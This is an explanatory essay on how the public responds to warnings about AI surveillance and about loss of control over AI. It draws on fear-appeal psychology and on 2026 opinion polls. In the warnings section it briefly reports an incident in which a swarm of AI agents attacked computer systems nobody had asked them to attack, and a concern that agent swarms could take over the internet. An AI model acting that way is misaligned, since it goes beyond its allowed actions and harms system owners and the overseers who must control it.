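# Fear, disbelief and fatalism: how the public responds to warnings about AI and surveillance

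## What the warnings say and how a warning can change behaviour

Most public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are of two kinds. One is that governments, companies or private individuals will use AI for surveillance of other people. The other is that AI itself may become so capable that nobody can correct it or switch it off, with consequences that could include human extinction. Both kinds now reach most of the public, and polls find a good deal of worry, but worry does not always lead to action. Some people who hear a warning become frightened, some do not believe it, some believe it and decide that nothing can be done, and some join a campaign or change how they live.

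Psychologists have studied how people react to warnings since at least 1953, mainly in health, on topics such as smoking, sunburn, AIDS and vaccination. Most of the terms for describing these reactions come from that research. They do not always fit AI well, because a person can put on sunscreen without anyone's help but cannot slow down an AI company alone.

### The two warnings

Warnings about surveillance concern tools that already exist. A roadside camera photographs licence plates, software turns each picture into text, and a police officer can then search weeks of journeys for a particular plate. Face recognition allows the same kind of search for a face, and other software can sort through messages or purchases for whatever its operator wants to find. AI's main contribution is to automate searches of images and records that people once had to look through themselves. Much of the data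 is collected during everyday activities. The sociologist David Lyon (2018), in *Exploring Surveillance Culture*, gives the example of commercial email, which is full of trackers that show third parties when the recipient opened a message and from which internet address.

The second warning is about loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The usual argument is that if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, each generation will arrive sooner, and people will have less time to learn how one system behaves before they have to deal with a stronger one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that progress could accelerate beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argues in *We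 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this acceleration has begun. He also cites an incident at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage.

The same person may give both warnings at once. When Amodei published a long essay on AI's risks in January 2026, Semafor reported that he named AI seizing power and autocratic states using AI for repression as two of the ways things could go wrong. The best-known warnings of the past thirteen years, with some less famous ones from 2026, are these:

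- June 2013: newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, on its mass collection of phone and internet records.
- 30 May 2023: leading AI scientists and company heads signed one sentence, which opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war; the text and the main names are in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
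- July 2026: the 1,171 employees published their statement.
- 7 or 8 September 2026 (reports differ): the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that gave ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) its headline.
- September 2026: Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities.
- By 12 September 2026: OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

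Blame is easier to assign for surveillance, because a person who objects can name the police department or employer that bought the camera or runs the search. But Lyon notes that people also post, click "accept" without reading the terms and look through strangers' pages, so a person who hears the warning may feel partly responsible for the surveillance it describes.

With loss of control, the harm would come from a system doing something no one told it to do. Responsibility would then fall on the companies that built it, but people inside them describe a race that no single company can leave. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and are "locked in a race to get there first". Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, blamed commercial pressure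 and fear of less responsible competitors. The people giving the warning are often building the technology themselves, which can make listeners see them as candid or suspect their motives.

The two dangers also differ in how visible they are. Surveillance was once marginal to most people's lives, but Lyon now calls it "unavoidable and unmissable". Drivers slow down for cameras and travellers hand over fingerprints, though they don't see how the records are used afterwards. Loss of control is much less visible. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that nothing in human experience resembles it, and that people's reference points are films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which make the subject feel like fiction. Their explanation is plausible, although they write as advocates who want the public to press for AI regulation, and they take it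 from older psychology without testing it on AI. The incidents of 2026 have given people real examples, but Amodei concedes that these are easy to dismiss because they injured nobody and cost little.

Research on how laypeople perceive risk offers a rough way to compare loss of control over AI with surveillance. Kim Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) draws on work by Paul Slovic that sorts hazards by how much people dread them and how unknown they seem. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste rank high on both, while bicycles and home swimming pools rank low. Slovic's list predates the present worry about AI, but loss of control has most of the features he ascribes to a dreaded and unknown risk. It is potentially catastrophic, new and hard to observe. Surveillance is harder to place because it is familiar and few people in a democracy expect it to kill them.

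Surveillance is happening now, although the harm to a particular person may come years later or never. Warnings about loss of control concern the near future. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Trippenbach and colleagues think people are bad at turning such forecasts into a sense of urgency because nearly everyone underestimates exponential growth, in which a quantity looks negligible until shortly before it is enormous.

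An individual can do a little about surveillance. Lyon mentions social media fasts and young users who find ways round the tracking, but he also thinks people take part in heavily watched systems because they have few alternatives. No household precaution protects against loss of control of AI. Amodei directs his three proposals at companies and governments: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states. The employees in *Pacing the Frontier* made their request to the US government. An ordinary reader of either document can vote, write to a representative, sign a petition or march, but none of these achieves much unless many other people do it too.

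### Terms for describing a response

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to act on it, such as a poster that shows a skin cancer and recommends sunscreen. Witte explains that a typical fear appeal has two parts. The first makes the danger look serious and likely. The second tells the audience what to do and assures them that it works and that they can do it. She adds that warnings about risk often lack the second part. The 2023 extinction statement lacks it too, since it ranks the danger but doesn't tell ordinary readers what they can do about it.

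The first part targets perceived threat, which has two components. Severity is how bad a person thinks the danger is, and susceptibility is how likely they think it is to affect them. A person can rate one high and the other low. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a student could think the disease serious but feel sure she would not catch it because she was twenty and healthy.

The second part of the message addresses two further beliefs. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. In *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), which deals with college students in the pandemic, response efficacy is the belief that social distancing prevents the spread of the virus, and self-efficacy is the belief that distancing is easy. A student who shared a small room with two others might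 have believed strongly that distancing worked but not at all that it was easy.

People seem to want this kind of information more than officials expect. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, European authorities tended to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear power stations in which 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40 percent wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened.

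Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about the change it wants. Parents have it if they expect the council to build a road crossing when the whole school asks for one, even if each of them thinks a single letter would be ignored. For warnings about loss of control, this is probably the belief that matters most, because one person can do so little alone.

Disbelief means rejecting a warning because one doubts the technology, the danger or the sincerity of the person warning. For example, in 1988 US health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public response was minimal. Witte reports that people assumed the level in their own home was below average and underestimated how harmful the gas was.

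Fatalists accept that a danger is real but believe that nothing can be done to prevent it. Witte gives the example of a sunbather who knows all about skin cancer and thinks "it's too late for me". Better evidence about the danger might have persuaded the radon households, but it wouldn't help the sunbather, who is already convinced that the danger is real.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

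For a warning to produce a lasting change in behaviour, a person has to hear it, believe it, feel something about it, judge whether anything can be done, act, and keep it up. The middle steps follow Witte's account, in which people weigh the threat first and consider the remedy only if the threat seems serious enough. This order is a simplification. A person may also go to a protest because a friend asked, and decide what they believe afterwards.

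A frightening message tends to have less effect on outcomes closer to actual behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally improved both attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on early outcomes such as attitudes. Evidence about behaviour is very limited, because only one of the studies measured it. In that study, a flipchart about tetanus led to the same number of vaccinations with or without the frightening material.

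Joyce, an invented example, is 52 and keeps the books for a plumbing firm in Ohio. In one week of September 2026 she comes across two warnings. The first is Coxon's, about companies gambling with everyone's lives. The second is a local news item saying that the police want to put up cameras that read licence plates.

People may not take in a warning at all. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11, but many of them may have just scrolled past a few lines. Anxiety may be one reason people scroll on. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises 1953 research by the psychologists Janis and Feshbach, who counted inattentiveness among the defences people put up against a subject that makes them anxious. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement, despite all its press coverage.

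If Joyce reads the warning, she may wonder why anyone would keep making a product they think could kill their customers, and conclude that the whole thing is advertising. Janis and Feshbach also listed a similar reaction, in which the listener turns against the messenger and rejects the argument as well. Joyce has less to doubt about the cameras, since one is due to go up on her road to work, but she may doubt that anybody would ever bother to look her up.

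People can believe a warning without feeling much about it. Joyce might tell a pollster that AI could end the human race and then think no more about it. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, messages about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, came last of six themes. Surveillance cameras start to bother Joyce only when she realises that they will log every visit to her sister's house. Too much feeling can also stop her from acting. Janis and Feshbach's third defence was avoidance, in which people forget the message, lose interest or play the danger down.

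Joyce now asks what she could do. Witte writes that when a warning does not answer that question, people fall back on past experience and prior beliefs. Joyce's experience is of a petition that failed to save the town library and a drawer of letters apologising for data breaches. She believes Coxon and is frightened, but she gives up, which is fatalism in the sense above. She may respond differently to the cameras, because the city council has to approve the contract, the meeting is open to the public, and she knows six people who would come.

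Joyce means to go to the council meeting, but it is at six on a Thursday, the firm's tax return is due, and she stays at the office. The vaccination review cites a pooled analysis of earlier research in which the correlation between people's attitudes and their intentions was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who intend to act may still not do so. Someone counting attendance can't tell whether Joyce thought the warning was nonsense, thought the council had already made up its mind, or was busy with the tax return, but a campaigner who wanted her there next time would need to know.

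If she does go, and the council puts off its decision, the contract will come back in the spring and she will have to find another free evening. If the council eventually installs the cameras, they will attract attention at first, but people will soon take them for granted. Lyon calls this normalization. Rules for AI companies would probably take longer to settle than a camera contract, and a campaign for them needs people who will keep writing letters.

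## How frightened people are, and of what

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them. The share depends a good deal on the question, because "concerned" is a milder word than "afraid", and because people will answer a question about extinction even if the subject would never have occurred to them. A respondent might say she is somewhat concerned about human survival, for example, but if the pollster had asked only what bothers her about AI, she would probably have mentioned software that does bookkeeping.

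### Human survival

In September and October 2026, pollsters asked Americans in three surveys whether AI might wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) about three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. POLITICO ran its own poll that month, and Landymore (2026) summarised the results in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. ABC News ran the third survey with the Washington Post and Ipsos, and reported it in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

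| Poll | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September; US adults | How concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| POLITICO, in Landymore | September; over 2,000 US adults | How likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity | About two thirds at least a "moderate" chance, including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
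| ABC News | 9–13 October; 2,545 US adults | How great the risk of human extinction from AI is | 33% "high risk" |

The polls agree more closely than their headline figures, which run from 33 to 73 percent, suggest. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", as quoted in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five American surveys. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The ABC figure counts only people who chose "high risk", and it is close to the 38 percent who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Roughly a third of American adults seem to regard extinction by AI as a serious danger, and about another third are uneasy about it.

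Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. This question only roughly compares the two kinds of warning, since people can use AI to harm each other through weapons and fraud as well as surveillance.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about loss of control without mentioning extinction. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent too slow. About 8 in 10 consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This doesn't measure how likely they think loss of control is, because people can want protection from a risk they consider unlikely.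 It also doesn't measure their priorities, because they didn't have to choose between goals. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important.

### What people bring up themselves

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, let people choose the subject. They built a website on which 330 Americans rated their fear and hope about AI from 0 to 10 and then described both in their own words. Only afterwards did the site show them what well-known people in AI hope and fear. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes and counted how often each fear came up:

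- fewer jobs: 144
- irresponsible use of AI, for example by businesses or countries: 66
- misinformation: 55
- AI becoming uncontrollable: 49
- a decline in inventive thinking: 42
- AI gaining consciousness: 19
- loss of personal privacy: 17

When participants described their fears in their own words, jobs came up almost three times as often as uncontrollable AI, the fear highlighted in the paper's abstract. If nobody raised the same fear twice, 44 percent of participants mentioned jobs, 15 percent uncontrollable AI and 5 percent privacy. On average, participants were slightly more hopeful than fearful. They answered before the incidents and resignations of 2026, so uncontrollable AI might well come up more often now.

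Worry about jobs is also common in ordinary polls. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In the ABC poll, 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, took part in the AP-NORC poll and told a reporter that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, but was much vaguer about where that might lead. A poll that asked only about human survival might count him as concerned without showing that his main worry was jobs. His answers fit the low score for existential risk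 in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

### Privacy and surveillance

Pollsters have asked less about AI surveillance than about AI in general, and their questions about surveillance mostly concern personal data. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted on 17–23 February 2026, 71 percent of Americans thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, 3 percent thought it would make it more secure, 10 percent expected little difference, and 16 percent were not sure (*Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure*, 2026). These answers cover hacking as well as surveillance, and people can expect their information to become less secure without feeling afraid.

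Each year, researchers at Chapman University in California read people a long list of possible dangers and count how many say they are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) reports that 52.7 percent feared government tracking of their personal data, which ranked tenth on the list. Slightly fewer feared corporate tracking (50.7 percent) and AI replacing people at work (49.2 percent). The tracking items do not mention AI, though AI now does much of the sorting that makes such data useful.

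Americans fear being tracked about as much as they fear AI taking jobs when a pollster names the danger, but very few mention privacy when they have to think of a danger themselves. Moreira and colleagues counted 17 mentions of privacy, which is an undercount because they placed unauthorised surveillance under irresponsible use. Even so, all 66 mentions in that category are less than half the number for jobs. One possible explanation is that people do not think of tracking as AI, because phone tracking was familiar long before chatbots were. Another is the normalization that Lyon describes.

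People who work on AI seem to connect it with lost privacy more readily than the public does. Moreira and colleagues also reviewed magazine interviews with 100 influential figures in AI and found 12 mentions of lost privacy, the second most common theme. The interviewers may have steered them towards the topic, so the comparison with the public is rough.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people in Chapman's 2026 survey were more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees. None of the other questions discussed here mentions cameras, face recognition or police searches. Other people may well share Joyce's fear of a camera logging every visit to her sister, but it is hard to find in the statistics.

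### The claim that AI is scarier than a relative's illness

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Americans fear AI more than serious illness in the family. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, specified cancer. The reports all draw on one Chapman survey, in which two AI fears entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and a world war involving the United States, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both fears concern society at large, and both ranked above a loved one becoming seriously ill.

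Chapman ranks dangers by how many people are afraid or very afraid of them, and respondents don't compare one danger with another. Someone who is very afraid of her sister falling ill and only afraid of what AI will do to elections adds one person to each total. A higher rank for AI therefore means that more people fear it, though nearly all of them may fear it less than a lower-ranked danger.

A modest change in opinion can also move a fear several places in the rankings. In the 2025 list, only 6.2 percentage points separated the second fear (a loved one's serious illness, at 58.9 percent) from the tenth. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, one of the Chapman researchers, warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story", because many other fears had fallen. Still, the survey shows that fear of AI's effect on politics and the economy is now common. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so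 Coxon's resignation and the other warnings in September did not influence them.

### The trend since 2021

The Pew Research Center has the longest comparable series, asking whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest wave, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

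| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022. That period includes both the first months of ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023, and the figures are not enough to separate any effects they had. A change of wording probably did not cause the increase. Pew asked a longer question about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and had switched to the present one by December 2022, but the answers were nearly the same both times.

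The national share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park report that the share rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

### Wording and samples

Pew offers a middle answer, and 37 percent of people take it. The Quinnipiac and ABC polls don't offer one. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, little different from March. In the ABC poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. The negative shares in both polls are only slightly higher than Pew's 52 percent, but the positive shares are roughly four to five times Pew's 9 percent. The questions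 differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it looks as if many people in the middle choose the positive answer when they have to pick a side. Roser is right that negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, although the ratio ranges from under two to one to more than five to one.

Another difficulty is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) draws on a June poll that asked 1,690 adults whether they agreed with statements such as "I feel anxious about the rise of AI". In that poll, 72 percent agreed that AI threatens human connection, but some of them might also have agreed with the opposite statement if they had heard it first.

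One older survey gives a rough measure of this bias. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), in which 1,099 Americans rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) between May and July 2023. One statement supported government regulation that slows down AI, and another opposed it. A consistent person who gives the first a 5 should give the second a 3, so the two ratings should add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, a total of 8.30, so people leaned towards agreeing by only about 0.15 points per statement. If the bias is similar in other surveys, it inflates reported worry about AI somewhat but does not create it.

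The choice of sample can matter more. Roser left out every poll based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and gives an example of how they can mislead. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel recruited at random, the figure was 3 percent. Moreira and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. They matched the participants to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, but people who enjoy online surveys may still differ from others in how they feel about computers, so the order of the fears in that study is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

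### Other countries

Nearly all of these figures are American, and the United States is unusual. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, in which negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, added that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were near the top for worry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes growing concern in Britain, after a week of warnings about the technology.

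Diego-Rosell called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon", which is hard to reconcile with the worry in Egypt and Palestine. He suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry some of it into their answers about AI, but said the data could not show how much. Gault suggests Americans may also be worried because company insiders have been telling them for months that AI could kill everyone. Both explanations could be true, but neither would explain why people in Malta are so worried.

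Frequent users of AI generally trust it more and worry about it less, and Marketplace reports the same pattern in the Chapman survey. But Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Both findings can be true if something else, such as the news people read, raises worry among users and non-users alike in those countries. Diego-Rosell said that Gallup does not know whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust AI use it more, so it is not safe to assume that frightened people will calm down once they have tried a chatbot.

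### Fear, worry, anger and sadness

Pollsters often use the word "concerned", which can stand for several emotions that tend to lead to different behaviour. Fear is a response to a danger that feels close, and it makes people want to escape or find protection. Worry is milder and lasts longer. A worried person keeps thinking about something that may go wrong, which can lead her to look for information or just keep her awake. Anger usually requires someone to blame, and it makes people more willing to confront whoever that is. Sadness follows a loss that seems permanent, and sad people often withdraw. These are only tendencies, and the same person may feel all four about AI in a single day.

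Two people in the AP-NORC poll were concerned about AI in different ways. Theusch, the truck driver, was worried and said he had no control over what happens. Stephanie Stewart, who teaches science at a junior high school in Utah, said she was frustrated with President Trump for letting AI companies do "whatever they want". She would probably be easier to recruit for a campaign, because she has someone to blame and knows what she wants him to do. Yet both might give the same answer if a poll asked how concerned they were. The fear that people will become less inventive, mentioned 42 times in the study by Moreira and colleagues, may be closer to sadness.

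It is easier to name a culprit for surveillance than for loss of control, so warnings about surveillance may produce more anger, while warnings about loss of control may produce more fear and worry. None of these polls distinguished between these emotions well enough to test that.

Good evidence on clinical distress is scarce. People who agree that they feel "anxious" about AI are using the word in its everyday sense, and most of them presumably work and sleep as usual. To find out whether AI is making people ill, researchers would have to ask about symptoms such as panic or lost sleep, how long they lasted and whether they interfered with daily life. They would also need to know how anxious the same people were beforehand, because someone with an anxiety disorder may worry about whatever is in the news. The polls described here measured none of this. Some people may be suffering badly from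 fear of AI, but their number can't be estimated from the 38 percent of Americans who said they were "very concerned" about human survival.

### Perceived risk and support for slowing AI

In the AIMS survey, fear of AI went together with political opinions. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk, which is close to what psychologists call perceived threat, by averaging people's ratings of four statements on the same scale from 1 to 7. The statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86, just below the midpoint. Harm "to me personally" averaged 4.39, harm to people in the United States 4.94 and harm to future generations 5.07. On average, people saw AI as more of a danger to others than to themselves, as householders did with radon.

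The researchers then compared people who differed in perceived risk but were alike in age, income, politics, trust and several other respects. They expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. For each additional standard deviation of perceived risk, support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher, and support for banning the most advanced AI was 0.59 higher. On the original scales, someone who rated the risk 1.6 points higher tended to rate a slowdown about three quarters of a point higher and a ban about one point higher. Demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6 to 8 percent of the differences in policy views. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent.

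People who trusted AI companies or AI systems were less keen on a slowdown, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were keener, presumably because they expected regulation to work, which would be a form of response efficacy. The link between trust in government and support for a slowdown appears only after accounting for the other kinds of trust. The raw data shows almost no connection, because people who trust the government tend to trust companies too.

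These findings come from one survey at one time, so they cannot show that frightening people would make them favour a slowdown. Someone who already dislikes AI companies might rate the risks higher for that reason. The similar format of the questions may also make the link look stronger, since a person who tends to agree with statements will score high on both risk and regulation. The survey also measures support only as an opinion. One of the three statements it uses is "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development", and a person can agree with that without ever having joined a campaign.

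## How fear leads to protection or to denial

Two people can be equally worried about AI, yet one goes to a public meeting while the other turns off the news and tries to think about something else. Psychologists first explained such differences in terms of fear itself. Later explanations focus more on what people believe they can do about the danger.

### Janis and Feshbach's lecture on teeth

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on 200 high-school students in Connecticut. They prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, each with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasised pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described these dangers more factually, and the mild version rarely mentioned them. Three groups of students each heard a different version, and a fourth group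 served as a control. A week before the lecture, the students filled in a general health survey with a few questions about teeth scattered through it. They answered a second questionnaire straight after the lecture and a third a week later.

William Allen summarised the results in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. The strong lecture frightened students, and they learned as much as the others did. They found it more interesting, but also disliked it more and complained more about its content. The students who heard the mild lecture followed the advice most, while the strong lecture produced no significant change in dental habits. When the researchers presented an argument against the lecture a week later, the mild group resisted it best.

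Janis and Feshbach attributed this to the tension that fear creates. A frightened listener wants relief, and going over the advice can provide it if the advice is reassuring enough. If it isn't, the listener has a motive to ignore or downplay the danger. Advice on brushing may not reassure someone who has just heard about pain and disease for 15 minutes.

The evidence was narrow, since it came from teenagers' own reports about their teeth over a single week. According to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, other researchers repeated the result several times, but contrary findings soon appeared. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with a very frightening message than with a moderate one. One possible reason is that a tetanus shot deals with the danger in a few minutes, whereas brushing has to go on for life.

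Leventhal later proposed that people respond to a warning in two ways at once. Danger control means acting to reduce the danger, and fear control means reducing the fear itself through avoidance, denial or dismissal of the message. For example, a student who is given a leaflet about tetanus might get the shot to control the danger, or throw the leaflet away to control the fear.

### Protection motivation theory

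In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, which is more about what people conclude than about how frightened they feel. Protection motivation is roughly the intention to protect oneself. In the first version of the theory it was the product of three beliefs:

protection motivation = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy

The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) explains that the three are multiplied because a person has no reason to act if any of them is zero. A smoker who dreads lung cancer has no reason to quit if he is certain he can't get it, or if he thinks quitting would make no difference.

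Multiplication also leads to a testable prediction. Suppose people rate each belief from 0 to 10, and a leaflet raises perceived severity from 2 to 8. If a reader rates susceptibility at 1 and response efficacy at 5, the product rises from 10 to 40. If she rates susceptibility at 9 instead, it rises from 90 to 360. The leaflet should therefore have a much larger effect on people who already feel at risk. If people add the three ratings instead of multiplying them, the total rises by 6 in both cases.

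Experiments did not show the pattern that multiplication predicts, so in 1983 Rogers changed to adding severity and susceptibility. He also brought in self-efficacy, the rewards of carrying on as before and the costs of acting. Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, describe the revised theory as two judgments, which one can write like this:

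threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of carrying on

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of acting

Protection motivation rises with both appraisals. The formulas give only the direction of each factor's influence, because the strength varies from one danger to another. Rogers still expected the appraisals to interact, so that a frightening message would have different effects on people who thought they could cope and people who thought they couldn't.

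A woman who learns that a shopping app sells its users' locations might think it would be bad if a stranger could follow her movements (severity) and assume that her location is included (susceptibility), but the app saves her ten dollars a week (a reward). She believes that deleting it would stop the tracking (response efficacy) and knows how to delete it (self-efficacy), but she would have to go back to paper coupons (a cost). She may well keep the app even though she believes everything in the warning.

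Maddux and Rogers added self-efficacy to protection motivation theory through an experiment reported in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (1983). They gave 153 student smokers made-up essays that varied in how likely and how serious smoking-related diseases seemed, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to control the habit. Haag and colleagues cite the experiment in connection with a boomerang effect. If people can't do what is needed, making the danger look worse can leave them feeling helpless, and they may cling to the risky behaviour.

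It is still uncertain whether the effects of severity and likelihood add or multiply. In *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, Rogers (1985) told 89 students about an imaginary danger, varied its severity, its likelihood and how well the remedy worked, and found strong support for adding. But the National Cancer Institute cites work by Neil Weinstein in which severity and likelihood multiplied, at least when people thought the danger was less than 50% likely. Weinstein also pointed out that this effect is hard to detect by comparing groups in a sample of fewer than 400 people, and Rogers had only 89.

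Adding and multiplying the ratings for severity and likelihood give very different threat scores for a danger such as extinction, which most people would rate as extremely severe however likely they think it is. If both scales run from 0 to 10, someone who rates the severity of extinction at 10 but is sure it can't happen scores 10 out of 20 by adding and 0 out of 100 by multiplying.

In Rogers's theory, fear matters only indirectly, by making a danger seem more severe. The theory treats denial, avoidance, wishful thinking and fatalism as ways of coping with fear without reducing the danger. *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) found that few studies measure these reactions, so researchers have tested the theory much more thoroughly on who takes precautions than on who gives up.

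### The extended parallel process model

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) combined Leventhal's two kinds of control with the beliefs Rogers identified. In her extended parallel process model, people accept a warning because of what they believe about the threat and the remedy, and reject it because of fear.

People first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing, however good the remedy is. Witte reports that most households reacted this way to the American radon announcement, but that people who thought radon was probably a serious problem in their own home were more inclined to test.

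If the threat seems serious, the person then judges whether anything can be done about it. If she thinks so, danger control dominates, and she puts on sunscreen or books the test. If she doesn't, fear control dominates, and she avoids the subject, denies the danger or turns against whoever is warning her. Perceived threat determines how strongly she responds, and perceived efficacy determines whether she controls the danger or her fear. Each response also interferes with the other. For example, a man who denies that he could catch AIDS will not ask his partner to use a condom.

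Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach it, so the more serious the danger seems, the more willing they are to act. People with no confidence in it reach the critical point at once. Those in between are difficult for campaigners, because a stronger warning makes them more likely to act only until the threat reaches a certain level, after which they give up.

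The same poster can therefore have opposite effects on two people. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who run development campaigns, gives the example of an anti-smoking message that shows only the danger, which is likely to work on non-smokers but fail with smokers. This is presumably because non-smokers can avoid the danger by not starting. Pooled results broadly fit the model. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), strong warnings changed behaviour most when efficacy was high and produced the most defensiveness when it was low.

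### Scoring three people

In 1995 Witte proposed a simple way to find out which kind of control dominates in an audience. People rate statements about the threat and about the remedy, and the researcher subtracts one total from the other:

score = efficacy total − threat total

A positive score indicates danger control, a negative score indicates fear control, and zero is the critical point. Witte gives the example of a person with a threat total of 22. If the person's efficacy total is 7, the score is −15 and the person will probably avoid the subject. If it is 23, the score is +1 and the person will probably take protective action.

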